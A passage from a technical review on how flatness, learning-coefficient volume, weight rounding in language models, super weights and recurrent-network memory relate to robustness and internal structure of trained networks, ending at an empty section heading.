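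If another network receives 10·x1 in place of x1, the two amounts become 101/c² and 2c² for both hidden units, so c is about 2.7 for both. The hidden layer then holds about 2.7 times (x1, x2), without the uneven scaling of the input.

The general proof uses the same freedom to insert any invertible matrix after a layer and its inverse before the next without changing what the network computes. Because of this freedom, most networks with the lowest loss do not share a representation. But inserting such a matrix changes the gradients, and at the preferred solution, the correlations between the units' outputs must be proportional to the correlations between the gradients for those outputs. This condition and the known product of all the layers together determine each layer up to rotation and scale.

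If the random errors are equally strong in every output, the average squared gradient is proportional to the Hessian trace, so the theorem describes the flattest solutions. These solutions can still be sharp. In the example, the lowest possible trace is 16 for the network with evenly scaled inputs and about 114 for the other. Ziyin and Chuang note that badly scaled inputs can make the shared solution arbitrarily sharp, and the stability limit then keeps training from reaching it.

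Several other ordinary features of training also break the result:

- Weight decay balances the sizes of the layers in a way that depends on how each network sees the data.
- Without gradient noise, the final representation depends on the starting weights.
- Rescaling the correct answers changes the representation, although rescaling the inputs does not.
- If a network's remaining errors depend on the input, as they usually do in practice, the proof fails.

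Similarity between real models is correspondingly weak. On a scale where the theorem predicts 1, researchers have measured values of around 0.2.

Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to showing that flatness forces a single structure. But that structure is a way of encoding the data. The middle layers only rotate and rescale their input, and the network has no feedback or other way to correct a damaged weight.

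### Flattest solutions that memorize

Outside linear networks, equally flat solutions can have completely different structures. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on 100 examples of a task with 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, where the correct answer is the product of the first two. Small changes in the networks' design reversed the result.

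| Design of the network | All flattest solutions generalize | Sharpness-aware minimization generalized |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Batch normalization divides each unit's output by its typical size over the training examples, while layer normalization divides the outputs of all units by their combined size on the current example.

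The possible inputs are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and the bias matters because it allows a unit to be active at only one of them. Without a bias, a unit is active on half of the space. A network with biases can therefore memorize the training set by using one unit per example and outputting zero for the other billion or so inputs. A far simpler network has four active units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, and gives the correct output for every input. Both networks have the lowest possible Hessian trace.

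The trace cannot distinguish these networks because each example contributes its squared gradient, which has a minimum that they can all reach. The squared gradient is the squared length of the input (counting the bias as an extra input of 1) times the sum of the active units' squared outgoing weights, plus the sum of the units' squared outputs. This total is at least twice the length of the input times the size of the answer. A network reaches this minimum if its active units' outgoing weights are in the right proportion to their outputs, no matter how the units divide up the examples.

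When the network had a bias, sharpness-aware minimization found flatter weights than gradient descent with weight decay, but those weights generalized much worse. With layer normalization, memorizing and generalizing solutions can again be equally flat, yet the same method found one that generalized. Something other than flatness must have determined which solution the method found, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

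Flatness comes closest to determining a network's mechanism in the case with batch normalization. If the training examples are varied enough in a particular way, any network close to the lowest possible trace must almost completely ignore the 28 irrelevant inputs. In the experiment, the first-layer weights from each of the two relevant inputs had a combined size of about 42.5, against at most 5.65 for any other input. The four largest units detected the four combinations of the relevant inputs' signs. Flatness thus led to a recognizable circuit, but only in that architecture and on that task.

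### Volume and the learning coefficient

Another way to measure breadth is by the volume of weights that fit the data. Singular learning theory makes this measure precise. AXRP's *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics that covers deep networks. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and gives more probability to those that predict the data better, so regions with a large volume of good weights end up with more probability.

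Consider two tiny networks that should both output zero. The additive network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 for independent inputs of variance 1, so its average loss is w1² + w2². The multiplicative network multiplies a single input by w1 and then by w2, and its loss is w1²·w2². For a tolerance of 0.0001, the additive network's good weights form a disc with a radius of 0.01 and an area of about 0.0003. The multiplicative network only needs |w1·w2| below 0.01. In the square from −1 to 1, its good weights form a cross along the two axes, with an area of

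4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.22.

The cross has about 700 times the area of the disc, because either weight can take almost any value if the other is close to zero. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the disc's area by 100, but the cross's area by only about 7.

The learning coefficient λ measures this rate of shrinking. As the tolerance t approaches zero, the volume of good weights shrinks like t^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. A lower λ means a broader minimum. λ is 1 for the additive network and 1/2 for the multiplicative network.

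The learning coefficient λ and the Hessian trace each distinguish some minima that the other does not. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of a loss w^(2k), for which λ = 1/(2k). The second derivative at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, but λ is 1/4 for one and 1/6 for the other. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the Hessian trace is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1), while λ is 1/2 at both points. Rescaling the weights therefore does not affect λ, so the objection by Dinh and colleagues does not apply to it. But λ also does not reflect the network's fragility at (10, 0.1) under noise of a fixed size.

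With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lowest value of

n × (loss per example) + λ·ln n.

Suppose a broad solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a narrow one's, but its λ is 5 lower. The learner favors the broad solution up to about 4,200 examples and the narrow one after that. As in survival of the flattest, a broad solution can win out over one with lower loss, but here its advantage disappears as the data accumulate.

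Volume can also distinguish the two networks that were equally flat by Wen and colleagues' measure. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. In the memorizing network, each example imposes its own condition on the weights, and each independent condition adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 500. In the four-unit network, many examples share each unit. A unit satisfies all of its examples if it meets 29 conditions: it ignores each of the 28 irrelevant inputs, and its output is the right size. Four units have 116 conditions, so λ is 58. With only 100 examples, as in the experiment, λ would be about 50 for both networks, and volume would not favor the network that generalizes.

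The same count favors an integrator in the toy circuits of the first section, if the loss is the squared error of the settled output over several inputs. The cancellation circuit must satisfy two conditions, the right set point and a = b, so its λ is 1. The integral circuit needs only the right set point, so its λ is 1/2. This is the only calculation in this section that favors feedback. However, a circuit disconnected from its input also has a λ of 1/2. Volume therefore favors an integrator over cancellation only if the circuit cannot disconnect its input and has time to settle.

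Gradient training differs from Bayesian learning, so a solution's larger volume does not guarantee that training will find it. The commenter acknowledges this but reports mathematical and experimental evidence that the Bayesian quantities are still highly relevant to real training.

### The argument that broad optima are modular

None of these results establishes that broad optima are modular, which some AI alignment researchers hope to show. A modular system has parts that do a lot internally but exchange little information. If training reliably produced such parts, researchers might find an AI system's goals or its model of the world in a separate part of the network. Wentworth gave three arguments for expecting broad optima to be modular, but called them hand-wavy.

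The first argument is that if a module has many parameters but passes only a few numbers to other modules, many changes inside it leave those numbers the same, so the system keeps working. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* describes this as the intuition behind a research project on modularity and broad peaks.

The argument shows that modular networks have many harmless changes, but not that they have more than other networks, because a network without modules also has many internal changes that leave its output the same. Suppose that a network has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples with one output each. Keeping the outputs fixed imposes at most 100 conditions, which leaves at least 900 directions in which the weights can change. If one number passed between two modules must also stay fixed, that adds up to 100 more conditions, one for each example, and may leave only 800 directions.

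Wentworth also argues that a damaging change in a modular system affects only one module. This helps only if the system can work without that module, which requires redundancy or some other protection at a higher level.

The most mathematical argument is Wentworth's, which uses the determinant of the Hessian. For two parameters with curvatures of 1 and an interaction term c, the determinant is 1 − c². The area within a given tolerance is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant, so it is 2.3 times as large at c = 0.9 as at c = 0. With the individual curvatures fixed, stronger interactions therefore make the optimum broader. The cancellation circuit is an extreme case, with a determinant of 50 × 50 − 50² = 0, and its two parameters can change together without limit. Wentworth treated a larger determinant as a sign of a broader peak and so concluded that broad peaks have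 weak interactions between modules, but later conceded that a sign error was plausible. The Hessian trace does not settle the matter because it omits the interaction terms.

Later work moved from modules to the amount of information that a network keeps. The series *Selection Theorems: Modularity* began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research program, with Wentworth as mentor. In that series, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) argued that a network with fewer and smaller independent features lies in a broader basin. These features describe how the output on each training example responds to changes in the weights. Researchers disagree about whether they are the same as the features found by studying a network's internal activity.

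Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposed a cause for such breadth. Each training example has a gradient, which measures how the network's output on that example changes with the weights. If the gradients for different examples overlap, the examples impose fewer independent conditions, and more directions are flat. If two inputs produce identical activity in some layer, the network has discarded the difference between them, and their gradients are identical for all later weights. This makes overlap more likely. The four-unit network above fits this account, since it discards 28 of its 30 inputs and has a low λ when examples are plentiful.

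One commenter objected that the mathematics in Hebbar's post applies to nearly any smooth function and uses nothing specific to neural networks. Hebbar's early experiments did not support a simple version of the theory. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, neither the number of flat directions nor the simplicity of the circuit was a good predictor of which solution training would find. Further tests on very small datasets showed that networks with more spare weights were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions. Hebbar later wrote that the precise claim no longer seemed relevant to practical networks, although an approximate version might be.

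The less entangled code of digital organisms and the slightly clearer clusters in networks trained with dropout fit Wentworth's expectation. But mutating a program or removing a whole unit is a drastic change, whereas the flatness of a minimum measures the effect of small changes in the weights.

Wentworth also cites simulations in which modular systems evolved because their goals changed in a modular way, with some subtasks varying while others stayed the same. The AI Safety Camp group focused mainly on this explanation. The simulations varied the tasks, so they do not show that changes in a system's own parameters would also produce modularity.

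## Quantization: rounding the weights of language models

During training, developers usually store each weight of a language model as a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Before deploying the model, they often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it needs less memory and generates text faster. This rounding, called quantization, changes almost every parameter slightly and permanently.

### How far rounding moves a weight

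Four bits can represent 16 values. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −1 to 1, neighboring levels are 2/15 (about 0.133) apart. Rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most half that distance, and typically by about 0.04. If these errors act like small random noise, the added loss grows with their square, as in the weight-noise formula. Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between levels, so it should roughly quadruple the added loss.

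One large weight can greatly reduce this precision for all the others. If a single weight has a size of 10, the 16 levels must cover the range from −10 to 10. The step grows to 1.33, and the typical error grows about tenfold. The levels closest to zero are −0.67 and 0.67, so every weight between −1 and 1 rounds to one of these and keeps only its sign.

Developers limit the damage from outliers by dividing the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so an outlier reduces the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block. The scale adds 8/32 = 0.25 bits per weight, which is why OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a report on the company's open models, gives a size of 4.25 bits per weight.

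Many developers round a model's weights only after training. The training loss never depends on the rounded weights, so rounding doesn't influence which weights training finds. The rounded model works well only if training happened to produce weights that can be changed slightly with little harm.

Rounding can also erase small differences. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, both values round to 0.33. Rounding can therefore undo changes in behavior made by light fine-tuning or by unlearning (training meant to remove specific knowledge), so testing only the unrounded model may not show how the released model behaves.

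### Training with rounding in the loop

Developers can also include the rounding in training. The program keeps a precise copy of every weight, called the master weight, and repeats four steps:

1. Round the master weights to the available levels.
2. Run the network with the rounded weights and compute the loss.
3. Compute how the loss would change with a small change in each rounded weight.
4. Use this gradient to update the master weights.

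The fourth step needs an approximate slope because rounding is a step function. A tiny change in a master weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The true slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a program that used it would never change any weight. The straight-through estimator treats the slope as 1 instead, as if there were no rounding. *SiLQ* (2025) uses this estimator in a recipe that also adjusts the distance between levels during training and trains the rounded model to imitate the original one.

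Suppose a network has a single weight that should be 0.5, and the loss is the squared error. The nearest levels are 0.467 and 0.6. If the master weight starts at 0.38, it rounds to 0.333. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises the master weight to 0.413, which rounds to 0.467. The remaining error of 0.033 then raises the master weight by 0.0067 per step. The rounded weight stays at 0.467 until the master weight passes 0.533, then jumps to 0.6. The error is now three times as large and has the opposite sign, so one update undoes the last three. From then on, the rounded weight spends three steps out of four at 0.467 and one at 0.6, which averages exactly 0.5.

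The master weight is an integrator that accumulates the error until the average error is zero. Like the integrator at the stability limit, it is part of the training process, not the trained network. When training ends, the rounded weight has to stay at one of the two levels.

Rounding only the weights makes a model cheaper to run but not to train. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues explain in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that training becomes faster only if developers also round the activations (the outputs of the network's units), because chips can then multiply weights and activations at low precision.

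### Low precision in current models

Training with rounding is now common among developers who publish their models' weights. Several of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few for each token.

- OpenAI used 4-bit expert weights in post-training, the stage after pretraining, for two models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The experts hold more than 90% of the parameters.
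- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained them in an 8-bit framework and introduced 4-bit rounding of the expert weights, and of part of the attention mechanism, in post-training.
- Kimi (2026) trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward.
- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used 4-bit arithmetic throughout pretraining, for a model with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text.
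- *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers pretrained it in 4 bits for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then continued in 16 bits.

The pressure is therefore common, but in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Kimi models the 4-bit rounding began only after pretraining, when they already had most of their structure. DeepSeek also used the real 4-bit weights whenever the model generated text during reinforcement learning, so its behavior in training matched its behavior in use.

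Even in 4-bit pretraining, developers often exempt the parts of a model that tolerate rounding worst. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 108 layers at higher precision, along with the attention layers and several other components. An earlier experiment in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) had shown that protecting some of these was important. Such exemptions preserve performance, but they also mean that training doesn't push the most fragile parts to become robust to rounding.

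Pretraining in 4 bits still raises the loss slightly. At three points in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies.

Released models show similarly small differences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model on 13 performance measures. The 4-bit version did worse on seven, better on four and equally well on two, with an average change of −0.15 percentage points. The largest drop was on a test of work in a computer terminal, where the score fell from 24.4% to 22.1%.

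### Growing sensitivity during pretraining

Models often become more fragile as ordinary pretraining continues. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded their weights. They fitted the loss that rounding added with the formula

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/γ),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. The other letters are positive constants. Since a and b turned out to be similar, the added loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. The exponential dependence on P agrees with the noise argument above, in which each lost bit multiplies the damage by a constant factor.

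Further training improves the unrounded model more and more slowly, while the damage from rounding keeps growing, so past some point more training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this reversal in some of their models with the most tokens per parameter. Their experiments went up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so an error in a weight destroys more information.

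Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the same trend for other disturbances. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. With longer pretraining, the noise worsened the models' predictions more, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage to what the models had learned before.

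The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues explain the trend with a two-layer linear network whose layers are d × d matrices. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the ordinary loss by s². But each layer amplifies noise in the other, so with noise of size σ on every weight, the feature adds 2dσ²s to the loss. With d = 100 and σ = 0.05, this is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the loss with noise by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises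 it by 0.06. In ordinary training the network learns both, because the loss includes no noise. Training with this noise would favor leaving out the weaker feature, much as dropout removed the weaker job from the linear network in an earlier section.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the effect that Kumar and colleagues found to the learning rate (the step size), which developers usually lower toward the end of training. They rounded the weights of hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, then increased sharply as the learning rate fell.

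They also trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant before lowering it at the end. Once the rate had fallen, all the models had similar rounding errors, despite the tenfold difference in data. The Hessian trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. We would expect this if a high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions, as described two sections earlier.

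The results of Springer and colleagues do not fully separate the two explanations. The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. In the smaller experiments, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the rate fell over the whole run, so a run with 32 times as many tokens also spent about 32 times as many steps at low rates. The amount of data may still have some effect of its own, because Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the rounding error grow slowly with more data in 70-million-parameter models.

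Under either explanation, ordinary pretraining does not select for robustness to rounding. The final phase considerably improves the unrounded model but makes it more sensitive to rounding. Developers can counteract this without rounding the weights during training, for example by averaging the weights from several points in training. At 3 bits, an averaged model with 160 million parameters had a lower loss than every version trained with a declining learning rate, although it was worse before rounding. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also reduced the damage from rounding.

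### Single weights that a model cannot lose

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text. The table includes perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
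|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Remove the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Remove 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Remove the super weight but restore the activation it produces | 721 | 50.1% |

The super weight is in the MLP of an early layer, where it greatly amplifies an already large activation. The residual stream carries this activation through all later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model assigns too much probability to punctuation and common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also matters in other ways.

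Later layers can partly compensate for the removal of whole attention heads, but they could not compensate for the loss of this one weight. Testing robustness by deleting random weights would almost certainly miss the problem, since 1,000 random deletions would have about one chance in 7 million of including the super weight. Ordinary training never deletes weights, so a backup would not have lowered the loss. Dropout in the MLP would sometimes have disabled this weight by zeroing the unit that feeds it, but most developers of large models no longer use dropout.

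Not every model has a known super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models by removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed weights chosen for their size alone and saw no measurable effect. Those models may lack super weights, or their super weights may not be among their largest weights. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and the super weight of Llama-7B is not its largest weight.

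Mixtures of experts may be less vulnerable. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, removed candidate super weights from several of them, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that most such models spread influence widely because their training penalizes uneven use of the experts, whereas Qwen3-MoE's developers applied this penalty over larger batches, which lets experts specialize more. This explanation is untested. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that many mixtures of experts still depend critically on a very small number of experts. In Qwen3-MoE, these include the three experts where Wesel found the super weights.

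Developers have mostly dealt with outliers by protecting or removing them, not by training models to work without them. Yu and colleagues store the few super weights and the resulting activations at high precision and round everything else. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces outlier activations to particular directions in the weights and uses this finding to improve rounding. DeepSeek limited part of each MLP's activations to between −10 and 10 during training, which eliminated outliers and made training more stable without reducing performance.

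Another method rotates the numbers in a block before rounding. A rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which halves the range that the levels must cover. A matching rotation of the weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *ReQAT* (2026) found that such rotations removed nearly all the extra training loss from rounding the MLP layers most affected by outliers.

### What low-precision training changes inside a model

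Rounding a network's weights during training does not necessarily make it tolerant of errors in general. Rounding always changes a given set of weights in the same way, so training can favor weights whose particular rounding errors do little harm. Random weight noise is different at every step, so training with it requires tolerance of errors that cannot be predicted.

Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two weights and should be 0.78. With the 16 levels from −1 to 1, two weights of 0.39 both round to 0.333, which gives an error of 0.11. Training with rounding can instead produce weights of 0.333 and 0.467, which reduces the error to 0.02. The new network fits the available levels better, but it is no more robust, because its output is just as sensitive to any further change in the weights.

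Rounding does create pressure for weights within a block to be similar in size, but not for weights in different blocks. The earlier network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and should return it unchanged. If both weights share a scale, rounding leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged. At (10, 0.1), the smaller weight becomes 0.67, and the output is 6.7 times too large. If each weight has its own scale, rounding harms neither version of the network.

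Whether low-precision training also changes how a model organizes its functions is unknown. The developers' reports compare losses and test scores, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature, not internal mechanisms. Formulas for the loss do not settle the question either. Kumar and colleagues treat a model whose weights have P bits during training as if it had only

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

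parameters, where γ is again a fitted constant. If γ were 2.5, a 4-bit model would perform like a 16-bit model with about 80% as many parameters. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) adds that rounding the gradients acts like a loss of training data. A model would behave like a smaller one if its weights simply held less information, but also if it used some of its capacity for backup copies.

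A direct test would compare two models that differ only in training precision, counting how many copies of a function each contains and measuring how well each tolerates disturbances other than rounding. NVIDIA has already trained a model with 8 billion active parameters at both 4 and 16 bits, on a trillion tokens each, and found similar test scores.

There is little reason to expect such a test to find an integrator, because the master weights already correct for rounding errors during training, and the errors stay fixed afterward. Rounding errors last, as the theorems about integral feedback require, so an integrator inside the network could in principle correct them, but it would have to improve on the correction that training has already made.

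## Recurrent networks trained to hold a value

An integrator keeps its value when the error is zero, and a recurrent network has to do much the same when its task is to remember a number. The units' outputs feed back into the units, so the same weights act again at every moment. Remembering a number is the neural task closest to integral feedback, and the weights that hold the value may drift.

### The fine-tuning problem

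Consider a single unit that feeds its activity x back to itself with weight w. Without feedback, the activity fades with a time constant τ. With feedback,

τ·dx/dt = (w − 1)x.

If w = 1, the feedback exactly cancels the decay, and x can stay at any value. A brief input then changes x permanently, which makes the unit an integrator. If w is below 1, x decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). With τ = 0.1 seconds, that is 10 seconds for w = 0.99 and 5 seconds for w = 0.98. With w = 1.01, x grows without limit, by a factor of 2.7 every 10 seconds.

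A perfect neural integrator is fragile because almost any change in w destroys it. Stoichiometry can protect a chemical integrator, such as the antithetic controller, because molecules react in whole numbers that do not drift. A neural integrator has to cancel a leak that is always present, using a weight that can take any value.

Mistuning does less harm inside a feedback loop. Suppose the unit replaces z in the toy circuit of the first section, with k = 1 per second. At w = 0.99, its leak rate is (1 − w)/τ = 0.1 per second, and the circuit lets through one eleventh of a disturbance, as calculated there. At w = 1.01, the circuit remains stable but overcorrects by one ninth of the disturbance. A network holding a value in memory lacks this protection because it receives no error signal during that time.

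### Eye position and discrete levels

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in the control of eye movements. Neurons in the brainstem turn brief commands for eye velocity into a steady signal that holds the eyes in their new position. Seung proposed in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996) that the activity of these neurons forms a line attractor, a continuous line of resting states, one for each eye position, to which the network returns when pushed off it. Learning would have to tune the network's positive feedback precisely. *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* adds that keeping it tuned requires synaptic plasticity, or changes in the strengths of connections.

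The biological integrator can be retuned. *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (Okamura, Baker and Hirata, 2011) cites experiments in which altered visual feedback made it leaky or unstable. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* suggests that visual error signals sent to the cerebellum may drive the normal tuning. Such tuning would resemble integral control, since the weights would keep changing until the eyes stopped drifting. The robust integrator would then be in the learning process rather than in the circuit it adjusts, as with the master weights in low-precision training.

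In *Model for a robust neural integrator* (2002), Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues calculated that even with the slowest known synapses (time constant about 0.1 seconds), the observed stability of gaze would require connection strengths accurate to better than 1%. They proposed a circuit that does not need this precision. It uses bistable units, which switch on at one level of input and off at a lower level, and the number of active units represents the stored value.

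For example, suppose that unit k switches on when its input exceeds k + 5 and off when its input falls below k − 5. Each active unit sends an input of w to every unit. If units 1 to 50 are active and w = 1, every unit receives an input of 50. Unit 50 would switch off only if its input fell below 45, and unit 51 would switch on only if its input exceeded 56. The network therefore keeps exactly 50 units active for any w between 0.9 and 1.12.

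Koulakov and colleagues simulated a memory built from 100 bistable units, each made of three neurons. The memory did not drift when they changed the feedback strength by 8% in either direction. A second version, in which single neurons were bistable, tolerated changes of 20%. It also worked when they drew the neurons' electrical properties at random, because the design needs units with different thresholds.

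This robustness comes with lower resolution. In the example with 50 active units, an outside input smaller than 6 has no lasting effect, so an integral controller built this way would leave small errors uncorrected. The size of each step is not robust, and Koulakov and colleagues had to adjust the input pulses after changing the feedback strength to keep the steps uniform. *Robust persistent neural activity in a model integrator with multiple hysteretic dendrites* (2003) addresses the large jumps in firing rate in such models by giving each neuron several bistable compartments.

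Memories that only need to distinguish a few states can tolerate still more error in their weights. The hand-designed network in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) maintained its memory state under noise of up to 30% on all its weights. But this noise fluctuated, so the errors partly cancelled over time, and the test did not include lasting errors.

### What survives a small change

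Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues argue in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) that the fragility of continuous attractors matters less than it seems. A continuous attractor is a continuous set of resting states, such as a line or a ring, that attracts nearby activity. Almost any change in the weights destroys the set, but some of its useful behavior remains.

One of their examples has two units, each with a constant input of 1, that inhibit each other with strength 1. At rest their activities add to 1, and the difference between them can store a value. If both strengths fall to 0.99, the difference decays at a rate of 0.01 per time constant of the units. The sum still returns to its resting level at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast. If the strengths rise to 1.01, the difference grows slowly until one unit falls silent. In both cases activity stays close to the original line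 of resting states and drifts along it, and after 10 time constants the stored difference has changed by only about 10%.

A theorem by Fenichel generalizes this example. If a continuous attractor is bounded and attracts nearby activity strongly enough, any sufficiently small change in the dynamics leaves a "slow manifold" close to it. This set of states has the same shape as the original attractor and still attracts nearby activity, but activity drifts slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues show that the average error after time t is at most t times the fastest drift speed. A drift that takes a thousand seconds would therefore hardly affect a memory that has to last ten seconds.

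They then trained networks to see whether such approximate memories appear in practice. The networks included simple recurrent networks with three kinds of unit, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, two designs with gates that control how much of the old state to keep. For each type, they trained ten networks at each of three sizes, on two tasks:

- In the first task, the network received an angular velocity for 256 steps and had to report the resulting heading.
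- In the second, it saw a target on a circle and had to indicate the target's position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

Networks that learned a task well stored the angle on a slow manifold, usually a ring on which stable and unstable resting points alternated. Less often, activity kept cycling on a slow, doughnut-shaped surface. For the heading task, the error over the trained duration stayed within the theoretical bound, but networks equally accurate over that time could have very different errors later. For example, on a ring with ten evenly spaced stable points, a stored angle could eventually drift by up to 18°.

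Ságodi and colleagues also argue from robustness to structure. They show that a network must be close to a continuous attractor if its activity corresponds smoothly to the stored value, the value drifts slowly, and the memory withstands both disturbances to its activity and small changes to its dynamics. This is an approximate counterpart of a necessity theorem, but a network with the required structure can still drift after its weights change. The training added noise to the networks' activity, not their weights. Ságodi and colleagues consider this noise, combined with stochastic gradient descent, enough to satisfy both robustness conditions.

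Later work found that the result depends on the network's design. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) could not get LSTMs or GRUs to learn the delayed-target task, and on the heading task those networks mostly formed separate stable points. A network in which one group of units divides the activity of another learned both tasks, and on the delayed-target task it came close to forming a continuous ring.

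### What training favors

Training can favor a line attractor without any pressure for robustness. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. Unless the delay is short, the smallest weights that solve the task create a single persistent pattern of activity, with feedback just below 1. Gradient descent that starts from small weights finds a similar solution. If the networks must instead minimize their activity, the best ones pass the number along a chain of units that amplifies it just in time for the output. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, derived how linear networks acquire such a long memory when gradient descent trains them to integrate random input.

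Noise on the weights would work against this solution. Suppose the single unit above must hold a value of 1 for a time T, and the loss is the squared error at the end:

L = (e^((w − 1)T/τ) − 1)².

The second derivative of the loss at w = 1 is 2(T/τ)². With τ = 0.1 seconds, it is 200 for a delay of one second and 20,000 for ten seconds, so the minimum is sharper for longer delays. If w has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 that stays constant during each trial, the average loss is about 0.01 after one second and about 5 after ten. A unit that retained nothing of the value would have a loss of only 1. The sharpness also limits the size of training steps, because gradient descent cannot settle at the ten-second solution with a step size above 0.0001.

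Weight noise should therefore favor memories that depend less on an exact weight. Such memories could use discrete levels or a longer time constant. Raising τ from 0.1 to 1 second, for example, extends the memory at w = 0.99 from 10 to 100 seconds. *Adapting to time* (2024) reports a related effect in spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. When these networks evolved with noise on their weights, adaptable time constants compensated for part of the damage, and adaptable delays improved robustness further. The noise did not affect the time constants, so evolution could rely on them.

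Other designs also avoid exact tuning. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) describes gated networks that form continuous memories over a wide range of parameters. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) proposes storing a value in ongoing oscillations, which survive small changes in the weights. But a weight change can alter an oscillation's speed. If an oscillation that repeats every second speeds up by 1%, its phase is off by 36° after ten seconds, unless the network measures that phase against another oscillation that has sped up by the same percentage.

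### Training with noise on the weights

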